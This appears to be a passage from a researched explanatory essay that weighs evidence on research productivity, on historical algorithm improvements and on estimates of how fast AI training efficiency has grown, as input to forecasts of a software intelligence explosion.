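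Guzey and colleagues make a stronger case about medicine. Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress by the years added to life expectancy, not its percentage growth, because life expectancy has tended to rise in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues object that choosing the unit to fit the historical trend makes the output of ideas look constant whatever the pace of progress, so research productivity moves in the opposite direction to the number of researchers. They also point out that crop yields and total factor productivity have grown roughly in a straight line, yet Bloom and colleagues use percentages for both. This makes the results for different fields hard to compare. The 2017 table leaves out β for the medical cases because it would depend on the units.

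### How reliable are the figures?

The 18-fold rise in research effort for chips depends on which research one counts. Companies such as Intel now work on many things besides packing transistors onto chips. About 75% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors in 1970, but only 8% in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues count only the share of each company's research that matches its share of semiconductor patents, effort rises 8-fold. Counting all of the semiconductor firms' research gives a 26-fold rise, and counting only Intel's gives a 347-fold rise, mainly because Intel was tiny in 1971.

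Guzey and colleagues start from the 8-fold figure and apply further corrections. Semiconductor researchers also work on solar cells and sensors, which might halve the relevant effort. The most talented engineers may have moved into software, which could make the average semiconductor researcher a quarter as productive as before. Ageing, bureaucratic companies might also halve each researcher's effectiveness. All the corrections together would turn an 18-fold decline in research productivity into a doubling.

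They present this as an exercise and say they find it implausible that chip research became no harder at all. The sizes of the corrections are guesses, and the one for talent may partly double-count, since dividing spending by wages already gives less weight to lower-paid researchers. The exercise does show that the 18-fold figure is uncertain. But every correction of this kind raises the estimated returns to research. If the industry achieved its doublings with less than an 18-fold increase in effort, r was higher than 5. With the 8-fold count, r is about 7, but with the Intel-only count it is about 2.5.

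The figures for the whole economy are much weaker evidence, because many things besides new ideas affect total factor productivity. Guzey and colleagues note that it fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000 and crop yields rose by 16%. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Free products can even reduce measured output. When Wikipedia replaced encyclopaedias that people had paid for, those sales disappeared from the statistics, although readers had far more information than before.

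Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that some changes in total factor productivity come from workers and money moving between companies rather than from innovation. They argue that reasonable adjustments would not remove the downward trend. They may be right about the direction, but the β of 3.4 is still a very rough estimate, and forecasters should be careful about applying it to AI.

Crop yields have a similar weakness, because farming could slow down for reasons other than ideas getting harder to find. Pardey and Alston (2024), in *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box*, find that American farm productivity growth surged in the middle of the twentieth century and later slowed substantially. The explanations they examine include a large wave of related inventions and the restructuring of American farming, which is now largely complete. One-time changes like these can make the period after them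 look unproductive.

### Are ideas harder to find, or harder to sell?

A newer line of research accepts that growth now takes more research effort but disputes the cause. Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so anything that keeps a good idea from being used looks like a shortage of ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of farmers who do not buy new seeds, perhaps because they have not heard of them or consider them risky. Crop yields would then stagnate even if the seeds were better than earlier ones.

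Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, try to count ideas more directly by comparing the patents of all American companies over 45 years with spending on research. Patents per unit of research have risen on average. Companies that patent more grow more productive, and this relationship has been fairly steady. The growth that remains after taking patents into account has declined.

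According to Asterisk's account of the work, the average company's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by about 50% since 1977, but the ratio varies so much that Fort and colleagues cannot be sure it increased. Because companies could be patenting more trivial inventions, the researchers also looked at breakthrough patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. The telephone and the typewriter score highly on this measure. Companies now produce about three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. But the stock market values the average patent less than it used to.

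Asterisk's explanation is that markets have become worse at rewarding innovation. Productive companies no longer take as much business from unproductive ones, and companies that have fallen behind find it harder to catch up. If so, better science funding would raise growth less than stronger competition would.

Patents are an imperfect measure too, because companies can change what they choose to patent and a single product may now need many more patents than it once did. The measure of breakthroughs helps with the first problem, but it depends on the wording of patents rather than on what the inventions do. Still, the evidence weakens any inference from the whole economy to AI. An AI company that finds a more efficient training method can use it at once, without winning customers from a competitor. To the extent that weak competition caused the fall in research productivity, we cannot use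 that fall to judge how hard the next algorithmic improvement will be to find.

This explanation does not work for chips, because Bloom and colleagues measured transistor numbers, not the industry's sales. The decline in researchers' average ability that Ekerdt and Wu describe is more relevant for chips, since an industry that expands its research 18-fold may have to hire less able people. Bloom and colleagues' use of wages should correct for some of this decline, but only if pay closely follows ability.

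### Harder ideas and faster growth

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, accepts that ideas get harder to find but denies that this alone explains stagnation. In *Draft for comment*, an essay on Bloom and colleagues' work, he describes two reasons research might get harder: a new invention is only worth having if it beats the best existing one, which keeps improving, and people have to learn more before they reach the edge of what is known. Inventors are now older when they get their first patent, and research teams have grown.

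The second reason might apply less to AI systems. Every new human researcher must spend years learning the field, whereas a company that has trained one capable AI system can copy it with its knowledge intact. The first reason would apply fully to AI systems.

In *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, Crawford writes that people also get better at finding ideas, because they put more into research and do it more efficiently. His main argument is that growth has mostly accelerated over the long run, so these improvements must generally have outpaced the rising difficulty.

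The essay on Bloom and colleagues repeats a calculation by Romer that supports him. If income per person was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown 2% a year for a thousand years, people in the year 1000 would have lived on a hundredth of a cent a year, which is impossible. Growth must have been far slower for most of that time and then risen. Models in which the economy's growth rate rises with its size fit the historical record fairly well until about the 1960s.

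This is probably the best precedent for the argument that a feedback loop can more than offset the rising difficulty of research. Larger populations produced more ideas, and better technology could support larger populations. But estimates of income a thousand years ago are very rough, and the models stop fitting after the 1960s, when the acceleration stopped.

Whether returns diminish also depends on how broad a field one considers. Bloom said in an interview about the study that almost any single technology eventually becomes harder to improve. He thinks the real question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. Crawford argues in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* that people will keep discovering new areas as the old ones slow down. Guzey and colleagues observe that an economist a century ago, who would have had to study mechanical gears or vacuum tubes, could have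 learned that those devices were getting harder to improve but not that transistors would replace them.

For algorithmic efficiency, this means that a β estimated from one kind of AI model could be too high if researchers later find a better kind. If the data happen to include such a switch, the estimate could instead be lower than the true β will be until the next switch, whose timing is hard to predict.

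### How fast have older algorithms improved?

A better chip usually requires new factories, and a better crop usually takes several growing seasons. Algorithms from before the current AI boom are a closer comparison, since a new version can spread as quickly as people can copy it. The records show how fast these algorithms have improved, but mostly not how much work went into them. The records can therefore show whether progress slowed or stopped, but do not by themselves give a value for r.

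In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Katja Grace (2013) compared gains from better algorithms with gains from faster computers in six areas: logic puzzles, games, physics simulation, the factoring of large numbers, optimisation and machine learning. She estimated that across these areas, algorithms had contributed between half as much as hardware and about the same amount. Most improvements were small, and overall progress was fairly smooth from year to year.

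Rates of improvement differed widely. In competitions for programs that solve the Boolean satisfiability problem, which asks whether any combination of true and false values can meet a list of logical conditions, performance rose by only 5% to 15% a year. Some programs for mixed integer programming, which is optimisation where certain quantities must be whole numbers, roughly doubled in speed every year. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the rating scale that human players use, perhaps half of it from hardware.

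Grace warned that some of her examples had attracted attention because they had improved so much. People rarely write about algorithms that don't improve, so collections of well-known successes will overstate typical progress.

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson (2021) dealt with this problem in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* by starting from textbooks instead of success stories. They identified 113 algorithm families, each containing all the known methods for solving one problem exactly, and traced the improvements in each as far back as the 1940s. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them for entirely new purposes.

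How the rest compare with hardware depends on the size of the problem. For problems with a million data points, 30% of the families improved at least as fast as hardware did. For problems with a billion, the share was 43%. A short calculation shows why size matters. Suppose the number of steps an old method needs is the square of the number of items, n, and a new method needs n multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of n:

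| Number of items | Steps with the old method | Steps with the new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 10,000 | 100-fold |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | about 20 million | 50,000-fold |
| 1 billion | 1 billion billion | about 30 billion | 33 million-fold |

The same discovery can thus be a modest or an enormous improvement, depending on how much data the user has. If problems grow over time, old discoveries become more valuable without any new research. An analyst who always measured efficiency on the largest current problem would credit some of that added value to recent researchers.

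Sherry and Thompson's method has its own weakness, because it compares the theoretical number of steps in the worst case, which may differ from how long a program takes in practice. Some methods that are faster in theory are faster in practice only on problems far larger than anyone has. Programmers also often make large practical gains without changing the theoretical number of steps.

### What happened to optimisation software?

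Practical progress in programs for linear and mixed integer programming is unusually well documented, because researchers can run old and new versions on the same problems. Airlines and factories use these programs to make schedules and production plans. Linear programming finds the best plan when costs and limits change in proportion to quantities, while mixed integer programming also requires some quantities, such as the number of aircraft, to be whole numbers.

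Robert Bixby, who helped create two of the leading solvers, estimated that better algorithms made linear programming 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, and that faster machines made it another 1,600 times faster. On average, algorithms improved by about 66% a year and machines by about 59%.

A more famous example comes from a 2010 report by the US president's council of advisers on science and technology. A production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a speedup of about 43 million. Hardware accounted for a factor of 1,000 and algorithms for 43,000. But this was a single problem, and a striking example can exaggerate progress. Its gain from algorithms is 13 times as large as Bixby's estimate.

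Progress appears to have slowed since then. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch et al., 2022) found that algorithms for linear programming became about 9 times faster over the two decades, or roughly 12% a year. Those for mixed integer programming became about 50 times faster, or 22% a year. Hardware sped up both by a further factor of about 20. The pace for linear programming algorithms was less than a fifth of what Bixby found for the earlier period.

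The two studies used different test problems and compared different programs, so those differences may explain part of the drop. Koch and colleagues also point out that their averages considerably understate the progress. Modern programs can solve in seconds many problems that the old ones could not solve in any reasonable time, so no speed-up can be calculated for them. The slowdown in linear programming would fit a field that had used up its easiest ideas, but without a record of how many people were working on it, it could also mean that researchers had moved to other problems.

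### When a proof ends progress

For some problems, mathematicians can prove that every method needs at least a certain number of steps, called a lower bound. This differs from the gradual increase in difficulty that β describes, because once an algorithm reaches the bound, more research cannot reduce the number of steps.

Sorting a list is the standard example. Suppose a program can sort only by comparing two items at a time. A list of n items has n! possible orders (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n), and the program has to find the right one. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so in the worst case it leaves at least half of the remaining orders. The program therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is the number of halvings it takes to reduce n! to 1.

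For a million items, the bound is about 18.5 million comparisons. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones and never needs more than about 19 million. Eight decades of further research could have reduced the number of comparisons by at most 2.5%. An estimate of the returns to research based on this record would be close to zero, because the first researchers had already come so close to the bound.

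Other problems have more room for improvement. Multiplying two large square tables of numbers, an operation that neural networks perform constantly, takes about n³ steps by the method taught in schools, where n is the number of rows. No method can take fewer than about n² steps, since it has to read every number at least once. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and later researchers have brought it below 2.38. Nobody knows whether it can reach 2. The most recent reductions are useless in practice, because the methods are faster only on tables too large for any computer.

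A lower bound applies only to the problem as it was defined. For example, a program that sorts whole numbers can avoid the limit on comparisons by grouping the numbers by their digits instead. Developers training a language model have even more freedom, because they can change the network, the data and the training procedure as long as the model reaches the same performance. A proof about one fixed procedure would therefore rule out very little.

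## How fast has algorithmic efficiency in AI risen?

No proof establishes how far the computation needed to train an AI model to a given level of performance can fall, so researchers measure how far it has fallen already. Their central estimates of the efficiency gain range from less than 2-fold to about 20-fold a year. If efficiency doubled every year, a training run that takes 1,000 units of computation today would take about 31 in five years, while at 20-fold a year it would take less than a thousandth of a unit. The rate is one of the two numbers in the usual estimate of the returns to research, r, so errors in it carry over to forecasts of a software intelligence explosion.

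### Two ways to measure the rate

The simpler method tracks the least computation any model has used to reach a fixed score. A researcher picks a score, usually one that was once the best in the field, and records how much computation the first model to reach it used. The researcher then goes through later models in order of release and keeps each one that matched the score with less computation than any before it. Two models rarely get exactly the same score, so the researcher accepts any model within a narrow range. The researcher then plots computation on a logarithmic scale against release date and fits a straight line, whose slope is the rate of progress.

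Measuring the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance requires few assumptions, but the result depends on the level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used this method to check its main results. The computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, halved every 5.9 months, which means efficiency rose by a factor of 4.1 a year. For Megatron-LM, from the same year, it halved every 14.9 months, a factor of 1.7 a year.

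The other method fits a statistical model to all the AI models for which there are data, whether or not their scores are similar. A simple version is:

capability = k · ln(training computation) + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with a given proportional increase in computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Suppose k is 0.2 and b rises by 0.3 in a year. A developer can then match last year's capability with the natural logarithm of computation reduced by 0.3/0.2, or 1.5, which is about 4.5 times less computation (e^1.5).

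This method uses much more of the data, but it has to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more computation, and later models usually had both. Small errors in k greatly change the estimated saving. If k were 0.12 instead of 0.2, the same rise in b would mean a 12-fold saving.

### Image recognition and early language models

Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the first method in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They rebuilt popular open-source programs for recognising images and compared how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, the best such program in 2012. The computation needed fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes this as a 97.7% reduction. For translation from English to French, Hernandez and Brown found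 a 61-fold gain between a 2014 model and a 2017 one, or nearly 4 times a year.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) applied a statistical model to the same image-recognition test and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 9 months, which means efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports their 95% interval as 4 to 25 months. Hernandez and Brown's estimate of a halving roughly every 15 months lies within that interval, so the two results are compatible.

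For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by how well each model predicted the next word in standard collections of text. In their equation, one part of prediction error shrinks as a model gets larger and another shrinks as it trains on more text, and better methods increase the effect of each unit of size and text every year. They estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which means efficiency grew by a factor of 2.7 a year.

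They compared about 90 versions of the equation. The ten that best predicted held-out data gave a combined halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Since publication, Epoch AI has used updated data to widen the interval again, to an efficiency gain of 1.5 to 64 times a year, with the same central estimate. The economist Parker Whitfill also found a bug in the code, but it made little difference to the results.

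Changes in how researchers test models are another source of error. Newer models can use more of the preceding text, which helps them predict the next word. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate very roughly that the yearly reduction in prediction error from this change was 10% to 60% as large as the reduction from all the algorithmic progress they measured. One can reasonably count this as an algorithmic gain, but a test without long passages would show a lower rate of progress. Differences in how models divide text into units mattered less, and adjusting for them changed the halving time only to 8.0 months.

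The total gain over the long run is also less certain than a steady halving time suggests. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extrapolate from their estimated rate to get a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Early researchers did not train models with enough computation for such a comparison, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that gains are far smaller in small training runs.

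### Newer estimates

Language models now reach top scores on many tests within a year or two, so a single test can't track their progress for long. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts 38 tests on a single scale. It uses 1,324 scores to estimate the capability of 179 models and the difficulty of each test together. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach with different units.

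To apply the equation with k and b, they first estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same algorithms and data. Any difference in capability within such a family should come from computation alone. They had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

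The range across the three families was 1 to 50 times. The first two families gave central estimates of 5 and 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gave 20, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Other choices gave different answers from much the same data:

- Estimating k from all models at once gave 2.7 times a year. This is probably too low, because newer models' better algorithms make computation look more useful than it is.
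- Looking at the models with the best algorithms for their time, instead of the most capable models, gave 9 times.
- Estimating the effects of computation and date in a single regression gave 20 times.
- Tracking fixed levels of capability gave a median of 10 times, but individual levels ranged from 2 to 400.

Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also tracked fixed levels of capability. According to Epoch AI, he found a median gain of 16-fold a year, and his overall judgement was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025) used a statistical model and estimated about 3.6-fold a year.

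In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of running models instead of training them. They found that the price of reaching a given score had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. Some of that decline came from cheaper hardware and some from competition between sellers. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open models, which many companies can offer, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about a factor of 3 per year. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the factor was 3.22, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, as Tadepalli reports.

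Two recent attempts to combine the evidence give different estimates. Anson Ho, the lead author of both language-model papers, guesses in the Epoch AI essay that efficiency rises about 10 times a year once post-training is included. Post-training is the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or teaches it to reason at length. His 80% range is 2 to 50 times, and he says his guess might change from day to day. Tadepalli averages four published rates, giving half the weight to the rate for running models, and gets 2.5 times a year. One of the four rates includes only gains that are the same at every scale of training, which lowers the average.

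| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Training to match one image-recognition program, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training for image recognition, statistical model | 2.5 times | 1.4–8 (95%) |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Initial training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 (95%); later 1.5–64 |
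| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly initial training, statistical model | 3.6 times | 2–37 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly initial training, many tests on one scale | 6 times | 1–50 (across families) |
| Scher | Mostly initial training, fixed levels of capability | 16 times (median); 20 (judgement) | 2–200 (80%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running open models on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 (90%) |
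| Ho, for Epoch AI | All training, by judgement | 10 times | 2–50 (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Average of four published rates, for training and running | 2.5 times | 1.5–7.5 (95%) |

The highest figures are closer to the others than they look, because Jones's formula uses proportional growth rates, which correspond to the logarithms of these multiples. An efficiency gain of 10 times a year rather than 3 slightly more than doubles the growth rate, and so the estimate of r. The difference is still large in practice, since the halving time falls from about seven and a half months to three and a half.

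### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A company can lower the price of each answer by training a smaller model for longer, but the training then takes more computation. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting running costs tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times more training computation. Some of the gain in Gundlach and colleagues' figures may therefore come from developers shifting computation from running models to training them.

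Models that reason at length before answering, by contrast, do better on tests for the same training but use more computation on each question. Gundlach and colleagues find that the price of running the most advanced models has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, partly for this reason. A measure of training efficiency includes the better scores but not the higher running costs.

Even for training alone, many computation figures are guesses. AI companies often do not disclose how much they use, and published figures usually cover only the final training run, so they understate the computation behind distilled models. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, but could not always tell which ones were. Including the known ones lowered their central estimate of efficiency growth only from 6 to 5 times a year.

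When there are few models to compare, a single pair can produce an absurd estimate of annual efficiency growth. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold gain repeated every month for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

Post-training can make estimates of algorithmic progress too low or too high. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues deliberately left it out, and the later studies capture it only partly because companies publish so little about it. These omissions could make the estimates much too low. The Epoch AI essay cites earlier findings that individual post-training techniques were often worth 5 to 30 times as much training computation, and that the first reasoning models gained about 10-fold on science and mathematics tests. But these are one-time gains,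 and nobody has enough data to turn them into a reliable yearly rate. Estimates are too high when a study counts the better scores from post-training but not the computation used for it.

Developers may also train their models to do well on well-known tests without making them much more useful for other work. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for this by comparing nine tests on which leading companies report scores with ten on which they do not. Models appeared more capable on the first group by about two or three months' worth of progress, but the difference could be due to chance. This is some evidence that companies are not targeting the tests they advertise. It is weaker evidence that tests in general resemble real work, because a company could be improving its models on all such tests together. Even if developers do target tests, the measured rate of progress would be too high only if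 targeting had become more common or more effective.

The most serious objection to the statistical method is probably Whitfill's. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that the quality of algorithms depends only on the date, so that all laboratories have equally good algorithms at any one time. In fact, some laboratories have better algorithms than others, so the method can overestimate or underestimate the rate of progress.

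Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year while companies use four times as much computation each year, so effective compute rises 12-fold annually. One company uses 10 times as much computation as a rival and has algorithms three times as efficient, so its effective compute is 30 times as large. An analyst who assumes the two companies have equally efficient algorithms will attribute the whole difference in performance to the 10-fold difference in computation. If the analyst estimates the effect of computation on performance only from comparisons like this one, algorithmic efficiency will seem to grow by a factor of 1.3 a year rather than the true 3. If the bigger company's algorithms are instead a third as efficient as its rival's, the same analysis gives a factor of 29 a year.

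According to the Epoch AI essay, Whitfill argued that the true growth rate could be as little as a ninth of what Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated. That would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating to his own paper. The later study partly avoids the problem by estimating k within families of models from one developer, but doing so means it relies on only three families.

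Ho still thinks efficiency has probably risen several-fold a year, because different methods and direct comparisons of models point to that rate. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both used about the same training computation. He estimates from this comparison that efficiency rose by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. This is evidence against the slowest rates, but it covers only one pair of models on one test and does not by itself support a factor as high as 10.

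### Is the pace changing?

The training estimates in the table rise from 1.7 times a year in the 2010s to 6 or more in recent years, but this may not mean that progress accelerated. The earlier estimates cover images and the later ones language, the tests changed, and later studies included some post-training. Ho thinks progress may have sped up in recent years, but is unsure how fast it was before post-training became important. The estimates' uncertainty intervals also overlap so much that the true rate could have doubled or halved without anyone being able to tell.

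Most of the statistical studies cannot detect a change in the rate of progress, because their equations assume that the rate is constant. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues therefore ran a separate test that allowed one rate before a chosen year and another after it, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster in the later period every time, but the difference was usually slight and was pronounced only when the chosen year was 2017. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and that they could easily have missed a smaller one with their data. They also found no sign of a slowdown up to 2023.

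Measuring gains at fixed levels of capability is no more informative. From lower to higher levels, Ho, Denain and colleagues found yearly gains by factors of 5, 3, 400, 300, 10, 40, 20, 10, 2 and 2. Each figure rests on only 6 to 12 models, and raising the range of accepted scores slightly changed the 300 to 10, so the decline in the second half of the list is weak evidence of a slowdown.

There is better evidence that capability has been improving faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, almost twice as fast. Capability depends on computation as well as algorithms, so this need not mean that algorithmic efficiency rose faster. According to the Epoch AI essay, models kept improving over the following year or so without much growth in training computation, which would make better algorithms and data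 the more likely cause. That inference relies on the same undisclosed computation figures as the other estimates.

The method for spotting such changes also gives many false alarms. In tests on artificial data, it usually detected a real doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported a change 38% of the time on average when there was none. The increase in 2024 also fell just short of the twofold threshold the researchers had set for counting a change as an acceleration.

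Hernandez and Brown suggested in 2020 that efficiency gains of only about 2 times every five years, or 15% a year, would be a clear slowdown. Every central estimate in the table is far above that rate, but Whitfill's most pessimistic correction would put progress in language models below it for the whole period since 2012.

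## Did research effort cause those gains, or did compute and data?

Research effort probably did not cause all of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency, although forecasts of a software intelligence explosion usually credit it with all of them. A few old inventions may have become more valuable because companies trained larger models, and much of the improvement may have come from better training data.

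### Retraining the old designs

For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a team led by Hans Gundlach at MIT trained old and new designs to compare them. The oldest was the LSTM, a network language researchers often used before the transformer appeared in 2017. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a memory of what came before, while a transformer can compare the words in a passage directly with one another. The team also trained a modern transformer and a "retro" one close to the 2017 original.

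The models were tiny, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. Every model learned from the same web text. The team compared the models by their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word.

The retro transformer lacked four later improvements, such as a better way of marking the position of each word. Based on the team's tests of each improvement separately, the four together should have made training 3.55 times as efficient, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. The team suspects that a modern network with one old part does unusually badly because the parts no longer fit together, so testing parts separately exaggerates their value. Papers announcing an invention also tended to report larger gains than later comparisons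 found. Multiplying the published gains together would therefore overstate how productive research was.

Replacing the LSTM with a modern transformer made a much bigger difference, which grew with the amount of training computation. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as many arithmetic operations to match a transformer trained with about 10^15, and 29 times as many to match one trained with about 3 × 10^16. These factors come from the paper's 2026 revision. The first version, from 2025, gave them as 6.3 and 26, which other writers still quote.

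The gap widens because the modern transformer benefits more from extra compute than the LSTM does. No model can predict text perfectly, so the team subtracted an estimated minimum from the loss. Each tenfold increase in compute then cut the remaining loss by about 14% for the LSTM and 19% for the modern transformer. On these curves, the transformer's efficiency advantage more than doubles with every tenfold increase. An innovation is scale-dependent if its efficiency gain grows with training compute in this way. The four later improvements were almost independent of scale, since the retro transformer's loss fell nearly as fast as the modern one's.

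### A mistake that small experiments could not reveal

The team identified a second scale-dependent change by calculation. With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra computation to make the model larger. For ten times the computation, their rule gives a model about 5.4 times as large, trained on about 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase. Their rule is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained with it.

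According to the team's formula, the newer rule saves almost nothing at 10^19 operations, but it reduces the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 operations and 9.4 at 2 × 10^23. Researchers therefore needed experiments larger than 10^19 operations to discover the mistake. The transformer, by contrast, was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in tiny training runs. So researchers can find some scale-dependent innovations with little compute, even though most of their value appears only in larger runs.

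### Why the published totals differ

To estimate the overall gain, the team extended its curves to the amounts of computation that leading companies use. The resulting totals differ because they come from two versions of the paper and cover different periods:

| Total efficiency gain | Version of the paper | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3,360-fold | 2026 revision | 2012 to 2023, at 1.3 × 10^22 operations |
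| 6,930-fold | First version | 2012 to 2023, at the scale of leading models in 2023 |
| 21,400-fold | First version | LSTM to modern designs, at the 2025 scale of 2 × 10^23 operations |

The "over 20,000-fold" gain in the Epoch AI essay on algorithmic progress is the last of these. It happens to be close to the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extrapolated from their statistical model, but that estimate covers a period ending in 2023. The revised total for the same period is 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Better data, better ways of dividing text into units, or many small inventions that the team did not test could account for some of the difference.

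A 3,360-fold gain is about 11.7 doublings. The switch from the LSTM to a transformer trained by Kaplan's rule accounts for 8.5 of them, and rebalancing model size against data accounts for another 1.9. The remaining 1.4 come mostly from an assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. By this estimate, the first two changes, both scale-dependent, produced nearly nine-tenths of the doublings.

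### How growing compute can look like research

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates that if developers invented nothing new and kept training the same modern transformer with computation growing at its historical rate, the transformer's efficiency relative to an LSTM would still rise by about 63% a year. An analyst would see rapid algorithmic progress when using the LSTM as the reference, but none when using last year's transformer.

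*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in 2026 by the research organisation Forethought, uses the paper's original figures to estimate how much efficiency would have improved if training runs had stayed at 10^18 operations. The gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the gain would still have come from the transformer. For the same growth in research effort, this would roughly halve the estimated returns to research, r. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to about 0.6, from above the threshold for acceleration to well below it.

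An appendix by Cunningham and colleagues shows in a simple formula why the gains might stop if computation stopped growing. The usual assumption is that an AI system's capability is A · T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. They consider an extreme alternative:

capability = min(A, T) · T

min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms increase capability only while A is below T, because beyond that point there is too little computation to take advantage of them. In the table, A starts at 5 and T at 20, and A doubles every year.

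| Year | A | Usual formula, T stays at 20 | Alternative, T stays at 20 | Alternative, T doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 2 | 20 | 400 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 40 | 800 | 400 | 6,400 |
| 4 | 80 | 1,600 | 400 | 25,600 |

With fixed computation, capability stops rising at T², which is 400 here. Further research still raises A, but it doesn't raise capability until the company gets more computation. A software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would stall in the same way, even if AI researchers kept finding better algorithms.

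Under this formula, an analyst could also mistake the effect of growing computation for research progress. Suppose researchers have raised A to 1,000 and stopped working. As T then grows from 10 to 20, 40 and 80, capability rises from 100 to 400, 1,600 and 6,400. An analyst who assumes the usual formula would divide capability by T and conclude that algorithmic efficiency had risen from 10 to 80.

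In reality the dependence on computation is much weaker than in the second example, where doubling the computation doubles measured efficiency. By the MIT team's fitted curves, doubling it raises the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by only 25% to 30%. The curves also imply that if computation were fixed, the known scale-dependent algorithms would stop becoming more valuable, but not that new algorithms would be useless.

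They also don't show that research effort was unimportant. The transformer was only several times as efficient as the LSTM in the small experiments, and its advantage would have stayed that size without more computation. But additional computation would have produced none of this gain if researchers hadn't developed the transformer. Because the gain depended on both, there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. For a forecast, a more useful question is what research effort would achieve if computation stopped growing, but the historical record for language models contains no such period.

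### How much of the progress is data?

The MIT experiments could not detect gains from better data because every model was trained on the same text. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that data explains a large fraction of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. He compares Meta's Llama 2 (2023) with Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025). He says their architecture and training methods are almost the same, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions.

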